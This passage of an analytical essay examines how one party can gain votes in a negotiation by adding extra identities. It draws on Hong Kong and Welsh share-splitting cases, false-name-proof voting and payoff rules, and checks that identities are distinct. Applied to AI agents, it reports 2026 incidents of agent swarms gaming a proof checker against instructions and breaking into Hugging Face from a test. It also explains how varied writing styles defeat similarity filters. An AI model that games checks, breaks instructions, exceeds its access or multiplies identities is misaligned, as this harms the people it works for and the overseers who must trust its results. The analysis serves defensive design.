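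Copying was also tempting because it cost far less than raising the offer. Webb-site estimates that the December meeting would have rejected the deal by about 829 to 464, which suggests that the small shareholders' veto was real and that the bidders raised their offer in response. Adding HK$0.30 a share for roughly 3.47 billion outside shares cost the bidders more than HK$1 billion. The 500 insurance lots cost about HK$1.75 million, roughly one six-hundredth as much. At the rates in the Hong Kong Government paper, withdrawing a lot and registering it under a new name added about HK$6 in fees. Most of the money was not at risk, since a lot that cost HK$3,500 would bring HK$4,500 if the deal went through.

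Someone other than the bidder may pay for the extra votes. The insurance director owned 1.9 million shares himself and, according to Webb-site, stood to gain about as much from the takeover as he had spent on the gifts. In a larger group of bargainers, anyone with a large enough stake in the result may have a similar reason to add identities for the side they favour.

### One approval and one reversal

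The judge approved the scheme on 6 April 2009. She accepted that the brokers had tried to increase the headcount, but ruled that "the splitting of shares is not prohibited activity in Hong Kong", according to the South China Morning Post. She thought the innocent and suspicious explanations of the insurance lots were equally likely, and said there was no evidence for the suspicion that the bidder's deputy chairman was involved. She also reasoned that no court could have disregarded the votes of opponents who split their shares to defeat the scheme, so it seemed unfair to disregard the votes of supporters who had done the same.

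Hong Kong's market regulator, the Securities and Futures Commission (SFC), appealed. It had interviewed 91 witnesses and analysed more than 6,000 voting records, and attributed over 800 of the 1,404 votes in favour to share splitting and artificial arrangements. The SFC's *Court of Appeal publishes ruling in PCCW case* (2009) reports that three judges unanimously refused to approve the takeover because the manipulation was so extensive that they could not be sure the vote was fair. They held that splitting shares to influence a vote defeated the purpose of the statute, and that a court could object to it even if no rule prohibited it.

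According to Daniel Lam, the appeal court also feared that every side would register shares in the names of helpful friends until the vote meant nothing, which is the race to copy described earlier. Webb-site had predicted the same after the first ruling, and suggested it might give each of its readers one share in return for a signed proxy form.

It is less clear how often people had done this before. An expert witness for one of the bidders testified that speculators commonly split their holdings before such votes. Webb-site found that 18 earlier takeover schemes since 2005 had an average of only 57 voters, too few for large-scale splitting. But there was at least one precedent, a 1992 vote on a company called Chinese Estates in which 491 of the 644 shareholders in favour had only just joined the register.

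### Dee Valley, 2017

Under the PCCW ruling, a court could refuse to approve a scheme that had passed with the help of split shares. The ruling did not help when split shares had defeated a scheme, because a court could not approve a scheme that lacked a majority by number.

Two bidders competed for Dee Valley, a small Welsh water company. Its board recommended a scheme proposed by Severn Trent, a larger water company, at 1,825p a share, over Ancala's offer of 1,706p. Many employees and local people wanted the company to stay independent. *Dee Valley Group plc*, an account by Erskine Chambers, whose barristers argued both sides of the case, describes how one employee bought shares for £8,420, or about £19 each, and gave one to each of 443 people. This increased the number of shareholders entitled to vote by about half.

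Two days before the meeting, the company obtained a court order that allowed the chairman to reject the votes attached to the few hundred gifted shares. He had to report the result with and without them. The takeover scheme passed by 363 to 32, but would have failed by 363 to 466 if those votes had counted, even though its supporters owned 87% of the shares voted by the original shareholders.

The High Court upheld the chairman's decision and approved the scheme. Its main reason was that splitting shares abused the statutory process, however sincere the people behind it were. It also held that shareholders at such a meeting should vote in the interests of shareholders as a class. Hundreds of people had suddenly become shareholders with one free share each, and nearly all of them voted against the scheme. The judge inferred from this that none of them could have considered those interests.

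This ruling is harder to defend than the PCCW ruling if the aim is to stop one principal from voting many times. The employee said he had offered a share to anyone who wanted a say and had made no agreement about how they would vote. More than 300 recipients later said they wanted to protect their own or a relative's job, or were worried about customers, suppliers or the community. They seem to have been separate people with their own interests, unlike A's copies, which all serve the same payoff. A check that each voter was a different person would not have excluded them.

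A commentary published by the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2018) describes this as the first English case on splitting shares to influence the headcount, and questions whether the practice is objectionable at all. Erskine Chambers adds that if a long-standing small shareholder may consider jobs when voting, it is unclear why someone who joined last week may not. The opponents had permission to appeal but did not do so, and no higher court answered the question. In the chambers' view, the case depended on unusually stark facts, namely the size of the increase, its timing just before the meeting, and the newcomers' lack of significant money in the company. All three would probably be present if someone registered a few hundred AI agents just before a vote.

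### A veto for 0.037%

Small shareholders can also defeat a deal that has the support of most shares, without any splitting. In June 2014, the Hong Kong property group New World Development tried to buy the remaining shares of its subsidiary New World China Land, of which it and its allies owned 72%. New World China Land announced that 99.84% of the shares voted were in favour, but the takeover failed on the headcount, with 494 shareholders against and 255 in favour.

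The opponents held about 3.2 million shares, which White & Case calculate as 0.037% of the company. The average supporter held about 1,200 times as many shares as the average opponent. White & Case attribute the bid's failure to the headcount test and do not allege that anyone split shares. Mingtiandi's *New World China Privatisation Trips and Fails Over Cayman Law* reports that the share price fell by nearly 17% after the vote. The bid had offered a 32% premium, so the other shareholders lost the chance to sell at a price that holders of nearly all the shares voted had been willing to accept.

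A headcount also depends on who is counted. The court in the Cayman Islands, where the company was incorporated, told the organisers not to treat the clearing system's nominee as one shareholder. They instead counted each broker, bank or investor that had given the nominee instructions. This added 32 supporters and 36 opponents, but opponents would have outnumbered supporters even without them.

The choice of whom to count would have decided the outcome five months earlier at Glorious Property, another Cayman company. Webb-site's *Glorious failure in the Cayman Islands* (2014) reports that the company's takeover failed the headcount by 58 to 62, with 96.92% of the voted shares in favour. The clearing system's nominee had received instructions from 82 participants in favour and 35 against. Had the count included these participants instead of the nominee, the deal would have had a majority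 of 139 to 96 without anyone creating a new identity. Even that count would not have counted the real owners, because the participants were banks and brokers that could each represent any number of clients.

### What Hong Kong changed

After the PCCW case, the Hong Kong Government asked for views on keeping the headcount test, letting courts set it aside, or abolishing it for listed companies. At first it chose to keep the test but let courts set it aside. The legislature went further in 2012, and the new law took effect in March 2014. For takeover schemes, the law replaced the headcount test with a limit on objections. Such a scheme now needs 75% of the votes cast, counted by share, and the votes against it must not exceed 10% of all the shares that are independent of the bidder. For other schemes between a company and its shareholders, the law kept the headcount test but let the court set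 it aside.

The new rule moves towards weighting votes by stake, so splitting shares among extra identities has no effect in a takeover vote. The New World China Land proposal would have passed easily under this rule, since its opponents held only 0.13% of the independent shares.

The PCCW takeover would also have passed under the reform. Its supporters had 82.83% of the shares voted, and its opponents held about 8% of the independent shares, just under the limit. The Court of Appeal stopped the takeover because somebody had manipulated the headcount, which the reform would have removed. Of the voting shareholders who were on the register before the deal, 88% opposed it, and the reform would have taken away their veto. Whether that is a loss depends on whether small shareholders should be able to block a deal that the owners of most of the shares want.

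The reform applied only to companies incorporated in Hong Kong. By Webb-site's count, just 12.7% of the companies listed in Hong Kong were incorporated there at the start of 2014, while about 75% were incorporated in the Cayman Islands or Bermuda, where the headcount test remained in force. New World China Land could therefore fail the old test three months after Hong Kong had replaced it. English law also kept the test, and when Erskine Chambers wrote about Dee Valley, the court still could not waive the requirement for a majority by number. Australia had given its courts discretion to waive it in 2007, after lawmakers noticed that opponents could defeat a scheme by splitting shares.

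Even in Hong Kong, the courts did not drop the old headcount test at once. Slaughter and May's *Two heads are better than one* describes the 2020 takeover of Allied Properties, a Hong Kong company. The first judge said the scheme needed a majority by number as well as 75% of the votes, and refused to approve it. The Court of Appeal overturned that refusal in November 2020.

### Many agents and few owners

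There is much less evidence about AI agents. It shows that some people run large numbers of them, but not that anyone has used them to win a negotiation. Reid and colleagues give the best-known figure, which is for Moltbook. Its 1.5 million agents and 17,000 known principals average out to about 88 agents per person.

The average does not show whether anyone gained influence. If all 17,000 people had 88 agents each, a headcount would give each of them the same share of the votes as if they had one agent each. The average would also be 88 if one person controlled about 1.48 million agents and everyone else had one, but that person could outvote all the others combined. The number of principals is also uncertain, since researchers may have missed some owners and counted others twice. Some registered agents may be inactive, and people may have created agents for reasons unrelated to voting.

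Agent registries provide evidence that false identities affect reputation scores. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* recalculates agents' reputations after removing feedback that it flags as coming from false identities. In one part of its data, flagged feedback had affected 94.0% of the rated agents with a working service and 98.5% of those without even a web address. Some of the affected agents had no ratings left after its removal. A rating resembles a vote because each identity can add one, but a customer who sees a false rating can still go elsewhere, while a party that loses a binding vote cannot. The flags also do not show whether AI agents or people created the false accounts.

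In none of these cases did AI agents copy themselves to win a real bargaining vote. Such a case could have gone unreported, especially in a private negotiation where the organisers never asked who was behind each agent. So far, the evidence that extra identities can change a binding result comes from human shareholders, so applying it to AI agents requires an inference.

### Do copies act together?

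That inference depends partly on whether copies would vote the same way. Nearly all the extra shareholders in the two court cases did. In PCCW, 494 of the 500 insurance lots went to one side, and in Dee Valley, 434 of the 443 gifted shares did. AI agents were much less united in two incidents from 2026, although neither incident involved a vote or a negotiation.

In *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, Davide Paglieri and five colleagues at Google DeepMind gave 71 mathematical conjectures to 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro. The problems ranged from simple exercises to unsolved conjectures (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 472*). The agents had to write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Each agent had its own mathematical persona and working environment, but all could use a public board, direct messages and a shared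 library of accepted solutions. All received the same instruction not to cheat.

One agent found a weakness in the proof checker. tbreak reports that fake solutions then spread through the shared library and covered the remaining open problems within 27 minutes. Without human prompting, other agents examined the fakes, warned their peers, filed complaints and refused to continue the task. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes this as a case study, not a benchmark, so the 14% is not a rate to expect elsewhere.

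The agents shared a model and a prohibition, but their different personas and histories were enough to put them on opposite sides. This fits the earlier distinction between copying an agent's weights and copying everything it knows. The case does not show what would happen if A copied one agent completely and told every copy to maximise A's total.

To estimate roughly how much such disagreement could matter, suppose that A faces four rivals under majority rule and that each of A's copies has an independent 14% chance of bargaining for itself. The 14% figure is borrowed from the DeepMind agents only for illustration. A keeps its veto as long as the rivals and the copies bargaining for themselves together fall short of a majority.

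| A's identities | Strays A can afford | Chance that A keeps its veto |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 55% |
| 5 | 0 | 47% |
| 6 | 1 | 80% |
| 8 | 2 | 91% |
| 10 | 3 | 96% |

Adding a fifth identity makes the veto less secure, because A has one more copy that might stray and still needs every one. After that, spare copies protect A, as in the majority-rule model. But the DeepMind agents learned the exploit from one another, which suggests that these figures are too optimistic. If one stray copy persuades others, several may leave at once, and a few spares will not be enough.

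In a second, larger incident in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes the agents as a swarm that began by cheating on the test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

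So 58% took part. The count doesn't show whether the other 500 refused, missed the messages or were busy with something else, so it would be wrong to treat them as opponents. It does show that hundreds of agents can work towards the same end without an operator organising them, which might be enough under majority rule. If A had 1,200 identities and only 700 voted together, they would still outvote the other 500 and four single-vote rivals combined.

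Neither incident involved agents pursuing a bargaining goal that their operator had given them. The DeepMind agents that cheated broke an explicit instruction, and the OpenAI agents attacked a company outside their test. An operator's copies might therefore cooperate well, but for a purpose the operator did not choose.

An operator who only wants the extra votes can avoid disagreement among the copies by having a single program cast them all. The Dee Valley votes worked in much the same way, since another employee handed in proxy forms for most of the new shareholders. Disagreement becomes a problem for A when the copies also negotiate and can decide for themselves what to accept.

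## Rules that remove the gain from extra identities

The judges in the share-splitting cases knew roughly who had received the extra shares and when, but the organisers of an open negotiation among AI agents may know only that N identities have registered. The organisers could still choose a false-name-proof rule, under which nobody gains by using more than one identity. But such a rule has to give up something people usually expect from a fair division or a fair vote.

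### Three skills and two names

In *Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments*, Yokoo, Conitzer and colleagues (2005) study players who bring skills (including resources) to a joint project and can divide those skills among several identities. Suppose a project is worth 1 with data, a model and computing power, and nothing if any of the three is missing. B has the data, and A has the model and the computing power. Neither can produce anything alone, so a rule that treats players in the same position alike gives them 1/2 each.

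Now A registers twice, once as the owner of the model and once as the owner of the computing power. There seem to be three players, none of whom can do anything without the other two. Each gets 1/3, so A's total rises from 1/2 to 2/3, although A contributes the same as before. These figures follow from the Shapley value, which gives each player the average of what it adds over all possible orders of arrival, and from the nucleolus, another standard method.

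The example proves that no rule can pay players in identical positions equally, distribute the whole value and also be false-name-proof. In the example, the first two conditions require payments of 1/2 each for two players and 1/3 each for three, so A gains 1/6 by using a second name.

An organiser could keep payments equal and remove the gain from extra identities by distributing less than the whole pie, but the loss is large. Suppose a rule pays each of N identities the same amount, s(N). A player who adds one identity collects two payments of s(N + 1) instead of one payment of s(N), so to remove the gain, s(N + 1) must be at most half of s(N). Two identities can get at most 1/2 of the pie each, three 1/4, four 1/8 and five 1/16. Five honest principals would therefore share at most 5/16 of the pie, and ten would share at most about 2%. The remaining money would have to go to someone outside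 the negotiation, or to nobody.

### Paying for skills

Yokoo and colleagues instead give up equal treatment of players. They apply the Shapley value, or another method, to the skills and pay each player the sum for the skills it declares. In the example, each skill earns 1/3, so A gets the larger amount, 2/3, whether it uses one name or two, and gains nothing by splitting. Collusion does not help either, because regrouping the same skills under different names does not change the payments.

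However, a player may now profit from hiding a skill. Suppose the project needs the data and either of two models, and A owns both models. If A declares both, each model is replaceable. The data adds the whole value unless it arrives first, so averaged over all orders of arrival, it is credited with 2/3 of the value and each model with 1/6, which gives A 1/3. If A declares only one model, that model is as necessary as the data, and A gets 1/2.

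If the two models are copies of one agent, A loses 1/6 by registering the second copy. But A can gain from a duplicate when it has competitors. Suppose C, D and E each offer a model that can do the same job. With four models, the data earns 4/5 and each model earns 1/20. If A registers a duplicate, each of the five models earns 1/30, so A's total rises to 1/15. Paying by skill therefore removes the gain from splitting a fixed set of skills, but not always the gain from adding copies of a skill. Yokoo and colleagues leave for later work the case where a player can declare several copies of one skill.

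### The anonymity-proof core

To deal with hidden skills, Yokoo and colleagues start from the core, the set of ways to divide a joint project's whole value that no group could improve on by itself. With the data and two interchangeable models, the only division in the core gives everything to the data. If either model received a share, the data and the other model could produce the same value without it, and that share could be divided between them.

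A rule in the anonymity-proof core fixes one core division for every set of skills that the players might declare. It pays each player the total assigned to its skills, and never pays a player more for declaring fewer skills. Yokoo and colleagues prove that these conditions are equivalent to six requirements: payments do not depend on names, no group can do better alone, the rule pays out the whole value, and nobody can gain from hiding skills, using false names or colluding.

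This protection can leave honest players with nothing. When A declares both models, the core gives it nothing. To remove any reason to hide one, the rule must also give nothing to a player who declares a single model. A player who really has only one model therefore gets nothing, even though the project would fail without it, because another player in its position might be hiding a second.

Such a rule may not exist. If any two of three skills can complete the project, every division leaves some pair with less than it could earn alone, just as some majority of five equal voters can always improve on a division of the pie. Yokoo and colleagues also give an example with four skills in which every set of skills has a core division, but no choice of these divisions ensures that no agent gains by hiding skills. Their fallback, the least anonymity-proof core, lets groups receive less than they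 could earn alone, by the smallest margin that works. It always exists, but some groups may prefer to leave.

They also suggest that manipulation might be too hard to calculate. Under the ordinary Shapley value, deciding whether false names would benefit an agent is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. This is weak protection in simple negotiations, since anyone can work out on paper the gain from a second identity in the five-way pie.

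### The anonymity-proof Shapley value

Ohta, Conitzer and colleagues (2008), in *Anonymity-proof Shapley Value*, propose a rule that always exists and is much easier to compute. Let T be the set of all skills that could possibly turn up, and S the set that players actually declare. The rule calculates each skill's Shapley value once, as if all of T were present, and then divides the value of S in those proportions:

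payment to skill s = v(S) × Sh(s) / (sum of Sh over the skills in S),

where v(S) is what the declared skills can produce together and Sh(s) is the Shapley value of s in T.

In the two-model example, the data has a Shapley value of 2/3 and each model has 1/6. If A declares both models, it gets 1/3. If it hides one, the remaining model gets (1/6)/(5/6), or 1/5, so A no longer gains by hiding a model. In general, declaring another skill never lowers v(S), and it raises A's share of the total weight because it adds the same amount to A's weight and to the total.

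An honest player with one model again loses part of its share. It gets 1/5 instead of 1/2, although its model is as necessary to the project as the data. The division can also be unstable. When one player has the data and two others have a model each, the player with the data and one of the others receive 5/6 together but could earn 1 without the third player.

The rule may even pay for a skill that adds nothing. Ohta and colleagues show that some payment of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose there are four skills, a, b, c and d, and that a and b together produce 1, as do c and d, and as does any set of three. When only a, b and d are present, d is useless. If the rule paid nothing for useless skills, the whole 1 would go to a and b, so an owner of a, b and c could secure 1 by hiding c. To prevent this, the rule must pay at least 1 in total for a, b and c when all four skills are present.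 The same holds for every set of three, and adding the four conditions shows that the rule would have to pay at least 4/3 from a project worth 1. The anonymity-proof Shapley value avoids this contradiction by paying one third for d when a, b and d are present.

In random examples with 3 to 12 skills, Ohta and colleagues found that their rule's division of the value differed from the ordinary Shapley value by only about a tenth of the maximum possible amount. The difference is therefore small on average, but it can be severe in particular cases.

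Both solutions require the organiser to know every skill that might appear and what each combination can produce. They also assume that no agent can claim a skill it lacks, because the others would find out when the work began. That may be realistic for a software project. But in a vote on dividing a fixed pie, an identity contributes only its consent, which is needed only because the rules require it.

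### When the second vote must change nothing

Voting between fixed options does not require valuing the parties' contributions, but false-name-proofness limits voting rules even more severely. In *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, Conitzer (2008) considers rules that treat all options alike and may involve chance. He calls such a rule anonymity-proof if nobody gains by casting extra votes or by not voting.

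With two options, X and Y, the consequences follow in a few steps.

1. A further vote for X must never lower X's chance of winning, or one of its supporters would do better not to vote.
2. Once a supporter has voted for X, another vote for X must never raise its chance, or that supporter would add an identity.
3. The second vote for X and all later ones therefore change nothing, and the same is true for Y.
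4. Any contest with votes on both sides must have the same result as one vote against one. Since the rule treats the options alike, that result is a fair coin toss.

The most responsive rule left is to choose an option if it receives all the votes and otherwise to toss a coin. If B, C, D and E want X and A wants Y, each option has an even chance, so the protection against copying gives a lone dissenter as much influence as everyone else combined. A cannot improve these odds even with three hundred identities. Under majority rule, A would need three extra identities to get the same odds, by tying the vote at four to four.

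With more than two options, Conitzer proves that every anonymity-proof rule has the same form. With some fixed probability, it picks an option at random. Otherwise it draws two options at random and chooses the one all voters prefer, or tosses a coin if they disagree. An option that every voter ranks first can therefore still lose. If all five principals rank the same option first out of ten, the random pair includes it only one time in five, so it wins at most 20% of the time.

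### One supporter or all of them

The coin toss comes from treating both options alike. Organisers who are willing to favour one option in advance can avoid chance. Fioravanti and Massó (2024), in *False-name-proof and strategy-proof voting rules under separable preferences*, consider voters who choose any number of items from a list. They assume separable preferences, meaning that a voter who likes an item wants it included whatever else is chosen.

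Suppose a rule must make every possible selection achievable and give nobody a reason to misreport or to repeat a vote under other names. Each item must then pass either if at least one voter supports it or only if every voter does. Intermediate thresholds fail because a copy can supply the missing vote. If an item needed two supporters, a lone supporter could add the second, and a lone objector could do the same if blocking the item took two objectors.

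Organisers can set the threshold separately for each item. A consortium might let any one member demand an audit but require everyone's consent to spend money. This works for some questions, but five members could not use it to settle a dispute in which each side has a reasonable claim.

Under unanimity, an agent gains nothing from extra identities when the parties vote on given items, the setting Fioravanti and Massó study, because extra vetoes add nothing to the first. When the parties also propose how to divide a pie, unanimity removes the gain only if extra identities bring no extra turns to propose.

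*On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* shows that when voters are never indifferent between outcomes, the result can depend on which ballots people cast but not on how many people cast each one. This holds even if the rule only has to prevent identical extra votes. If a duplicate vote improved the outcome for a voter, they would add it, and if it made the outcome worse, someone with the same preferences would stay away. A rule that doesn't use chance must also favour some options over others, since it has to pick a winner when there is one vote for X and one for Y.

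One of the paper's examples is a more responsive rule for choosing items from a list, under which an item passes if it appears on more than half of the *different* ballots. Suppose A wants only x, B and C each want only y, D wants only z, and E wants y and z. There are four different ballots, and nothing passes. If A adds three identities that vote for x and y, for x and z, and for all three items, x appears on four of the seven different ballots and passes. Items y and z also pass, but A still gains if it cares enough about x. Removing exact duplicates therefore does not stop an operator from gaining this way if it can give each copy a slightly different ballot.

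### When extra votes cost something

All these results assume that extra votes are free. In *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, Wagman and Conitzer (2008) instead suppose that each voter has one free vote, pays c for each extra one, and values getting their preferred option at 1. A voting rule can then let each extra vote raise an option's chance of winning by up to c, because no voter gains by paying c for an increase worth at most c.

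If X has x votes and Y has y, with x at least as large as y and both above zero, the most responsive rule gives X a chance of

½ + c(x − y), up to a maximum of 1.

A unanimous vote still decides the outcome outright. When c is 0.15, the rule is certain to pick an option that leads by four or more votes. As the number of voters grows, close results become rare, so the chance that the rule picks the majority's choice approaches 1.

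Supporters who share the cost of extra votes can defeat this rule. If the options are tied at two votes each, the two supporters of X could buy two more votes for 0.15 each, raising X's chance from 0.5 to 0.8 for a net gain of 0.15 per supporter. Wagman and Conitzer prevent this by making each additional vote count for less as an option gains supporters, because a larger group can split the cost more ways.

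| Votes for X and Y | Majority rule | Extra votes are free | Extra votes cost 0.15 each | They cost 0.15 and supporters can share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 4 and 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.775 |
| 5 and 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.8125 |
| 5 and 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.5375 |

*X's chance of winning under each rule.*

Sharing is a serious problem in large electorates. If c is 0.1 and each voter's chance of preferring X is between one-third and two-thirds, the group-proof rule picks the minority's choice at least 40% of the time once the electorate is large enough.

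For AI agents, the main question is how large c can be. At 0.001, the cost used in the copying race, four votes against one would give X only a 0.503 chance of winning, and X would need a 500-vote lead to be certain of winning. The cost must also be large relative to what each voter stands to gain, so a fee that deters copying in a small deal may barely deter it in a large one. How much an identity costs depends on how organisers verify it.

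### Discounting reports that look alike

If the organisers cannot charge for identities, they might give less weight to identities that behave alike. In *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026) develop this idea for social media, where one campaign can post thousands of versions of the same claim. Their method uses a measure of distance between messages to give each one a share of the total weight, which sets how often users see it.

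Berriaud and colleagues call message weights clone-robust if they meet four conditions. Every message must get some weight, messages in equivalent positions must get the same weight, and small changes in wording must change the weights only slightly. Adding near-copies of one message must also barely change the weights of messages far from it.

The method for constructing these weights links any two messages whose distance is within a chosen threshold. In the simplest version, linked messages with the same set of neighbours form a class, each class gets an equal share of the weight, and its members divide that share equally. Because no single threshold can reliably separate copies from original messages, the method averages the result over a range of thresholds up to a limit α. It accepts any distance measure, whereas an earlier method in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) worked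 only for distances in Euclidean space.

Suppose A posts three identical messages and four rivals post one unrelated message each. There are five classes, so A's three messages together get 1/5 of the weight, the same as each rival, instead of the 3/7 they would get by headcount. If A varies the wording slightly, its gain is limited. Let ρ be the greatest distance between A's original message and any of its variants. With five unrelated messages at the start and equal weight on all thresholds up to α, the general bound of Berriaud and colleagues becomes

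A's total weight ≤ 0.2 + 50ρ/α.

When ρ is a thousandth of α, A cannot get more than 0.25, whether it posts ten variants or ten thousand. When ρ reaches 1.6% of α, the bound rises to 1 and no longer guarantees anything, so the protection is strongest against variants that are almost identical. The bound also loosens with the square of the number of original messages.

The method's promise for bargaining depends on what the distance measures. If it compares votes, all votes for X are at distance zero from one another, so B, C, D and E form one class, A forms another, and each class gets half the weight. If the organisers draw the winner according to these weights, the procedure is the same as Conitzer's coin toss. Measuring how agents write or behave would separate B from C, but it could also make A look like B if both used the same commercial model. Berriaud and colleagues leave the choice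 of distance open and argue that it should be transparent and agreed in advance.

### The same reports from different sources

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, shows that no measure of similarity can settle the matter in general. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and two agents who are each right 70% of the time both report that it is true. If one copied the other, there is still a 70% chance that the claim is true. If they reached their views independently, the chance is

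0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 84.5%.

The two reports are identical in both cases. A rule that depends only on their content must give the same answer in both, so it will be wrong by at least about 7 percentage points in one of them. A rule that discounts agreement to protect against copies must also discount independent people who agree.

Bara tested the problem by asking a small language model to estimate fictional companies' revenue from short memos. In one experiment, a program replaced the explanations attached to the estimates with ones that sounded alike or different, but left the estimates unchanged. A filter then grouped the reports by the similarity of their explanations. Changing the style altered the average number of groups by about 1.4, while raising the true number of source documents from one to four altered it by 0.04, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

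Changing the threshold would not have fixed the filter. At every possible setting, it either merged at least 84.6% of the pairs that sounded alike but came from different documents, or separated at least 84.6% of the pairs that sounded different but came from the same one. This was a deliberately artificial test of one kind of filter on one task, so real filters may do better when nobody is trying to mislead them. However, an operator like A would try to mislead them, and could give each copy its own writing style with one line in its instructions.

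Knowing the sources would help much more if the group were estimating a fact. In another of Bara's experiments, many reports came from a single document, and a simple method treated them as independent. Its 95% confidence ranges contained the true figure 94% of the time with one report, but only 26.3% of the time with 32, because the ranges had become far too narrow. When 16 reports came from 16 different documents, the simple method did as well as one that took the sources into account.

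In dividing a pie, however, what matters is the number of separate interests rather than the number of sources. A's three copies serve one payoff even if they read three different documents, while B and C have separate claims to a share even if they rely on the same document. A rule that weighted votes by independent evidence would reward A for giving its copies different documents and penalise B and C for using the same one.

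A repeated reading can also deserve some weight as evidence, because another agent may catch something the first one missed. Suppose the error in a document and the error in reading it have equal variance, and that reading errors are independent. One reading then gives half the precision of perfect knowledge of the document, two give two thirds, and four give 80%. Bara found that errors by instances of the same model were strongly correlated, so real copies would add less. When the pie is divided, however, A's second copy adds no claim, no matter how carefully it reads.

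Bara also points out that if independent evidence brings more influence, participants have a reason to hide that they share a source. A has the same reason to hide that its copies share a principal, and an organiser who sees only their votes and arguments cannot reliably tell.

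## Verifying that identities are distinct

If organisers cannot tell from votes and arguments which identities belong to A, they could ask every newcomer to prove that it is distinct before admitting it. Douceur argued in 2002 that computers meeting over a network cannot prove this without outside help, except under unrealistic conditions. His argument applies whatever software the computers run, so it covers AI agents too.

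### Tests and vouching

Douceur assumes mostly favourable conditions for the organiser, in which every message arrives and nobody can break the encryption. The organiser can learn about a newcomer from a trusted agency, from its own tests, or from identities it has already admitted. Without an agency, it has to rely on the other two sources.

Two strangers can prove directly that they are distinct only by doing something that one of them could not do alone. The organiser might therefore send every identity its own puzzle with a deadline. In Douceur's example, the organiser supplies a random value, and the solver must find numbers to combine with it so that a standard scrambling program produces a result ending in a set number of zeros. The solver has to make many guesses to find these numbers, but the organiser can check them with a single calculation.

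The puzzle has to be easy enough for the honest party with the least computing power to solve. If A has ρ times that party's computing power, it can solve ρ puzzles at once and pass as ρ identities. In the five-way pie under simple majority, A would need only four times that party's computing power to get a veto.

The tests must also happen at the same time. If the organiser tests newcomers one after another, A can solve one puzzle, free its machine and start the next under a different name. One machine could pass 168 hour-long tests in a week. The organiser could instead test storage by giving each identity a large file of random data and repeatedly asking for excerpts. This would eventually expose A's false identities, but honest parties would have to give up most of their storage throughout the test.

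Vouching has similar weaknesses. Suppose a newcomer needs two vouchers. Once two of A's identities have been admitted, they can vouch for as many others as A likes. Even if A can pass only one test at a time, it can pass B's and C's tests on Monday under one name and D's and E's on Tuesday under another, so each name has two vouchers. In general, A can get one identity for every group of honest testers large enough to supply the vouchers.

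To rule all this out, the parties would need nearly equal resources, everyone would have to test all identities at the same time, and any identity accepted through vouching would need more vouchers than there are dishonest parties in the whole system. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic for large networks. Five companies that already know one another could coordinate their tests but would still be unlikely to have equal computing power.

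The remaining option is to rely on a trusted agency, which some systems do implicitly. A network that counts internet addresses, for example, depends on the bodies that allocate them, and Douceur warns that an unrelated change, such as a privacy feature that lets machines vary their addresses, can remove the protection. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* found that about half of the papers on the subject either recommended certification by an authority or offered no solution. Douceur's result shows why an agency is necessary, but the survey notes that he gives no method by which it could ensure that everyone gets exactly one identity.

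### How a counterparty checks an agent

*Who is the 'I' in AI?*, the October 2026 proposal for decentralised agent identity, shows how a check that identities are distinct might work. It combines existing digital credential standards with a blockchain that anyone can consult.

1. A's agent creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps one private and derives a public identifier from the other, which it records on the blockchain. No office issues the identifier, so nobody decides whether A may have another.
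2. An auditor or model developer signs a credential about the model, which includes a hash, a short code computed from the model's weights. The owner signs another credential that sets out what the agent may do and until when. In the paper's example, an owner called Alice lets her agent trade up to $50,000 for 30 days.
3. When the agent approaches B, B sends it a fresh message to sign. B checks the signature against the public key on the blockchain, and then checks who signed the credentials, whether they are still valid and whether they permit the action.
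4. Alice can cancel her permission early by recording the cancellation on the blockchain. Since the agent might try to rush through one last trade, every large trade has to wait for about 13 minutes. A cancellation takes about a third of that time to become final, so a prompt one will arrive first.

This procedure would protect B from an impostor, but it would help B much less in checking whether three agents in the same negotiation all belong to A.

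| What the credential covers | What B can learn about A's three copies |
|---|---|
| The instance | Each copy has its own key and identifier, so B sees three agents |
| The model | All three have the same hash, but so does any rival's agent that runs the same model |
| The owner | B sees one owner if A used one owner identifier, and three owners if A used three |

The proposal lets owners identify themselves by ordinary means, such as an e-mail address, or by an identifier they create. A can therefore register as three owners, and all three signatures will be genuine.

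Authentication confirms that an agent is the registered one, but it does not establish uniqueness, meaning that no other party in the talks has the same principal. All of A's copies can pass authentication because none of them is pretending to be anyone else. Passports have the same limitation. A border officer can check that a traveller matches a passport, but only the issuing office can check whether the traveller already has another one. The office does this by comparing each applicant with all earlier ones, and the agent scheme has no equivalent step.

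*Who is the 'I' in AI?* accepts this limit. It calls its main result a theorem on "Sybil and Impersonation Resistance", but states after the proof that the theorem covers only impersonation. To prevent anyone from creating valid identities in bulk, the paper relies on the cost of registration, which it describes as prohibitive for an attacker who needs many identities. Yet its threat model assumes that attackers can register identifiers and copy models at negligible cost.

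The scheme's check on behaviour does not help either. It compares an agent's performance with its record and declared settings, and in the example it raises an alarm when the response time rises from 200 to 280 milliseconds. That could expose an operator who secretly switched models, but A's copies run exactly the model they declare. The paper supports its claims with proofs and the worked example about Alice, and reports no trial of a working system.

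### What an open registry records

The blockchain registry standard ERC-8004 has been in use since 29 January 2026. By 13 May, according to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, people had registered about 173,000 agents on the three blockchains in the study. The standard provides for separate registries of identities, ratings, and independent checks of agents' work, but nobody had yet launched the registry of checks on those blockchains.

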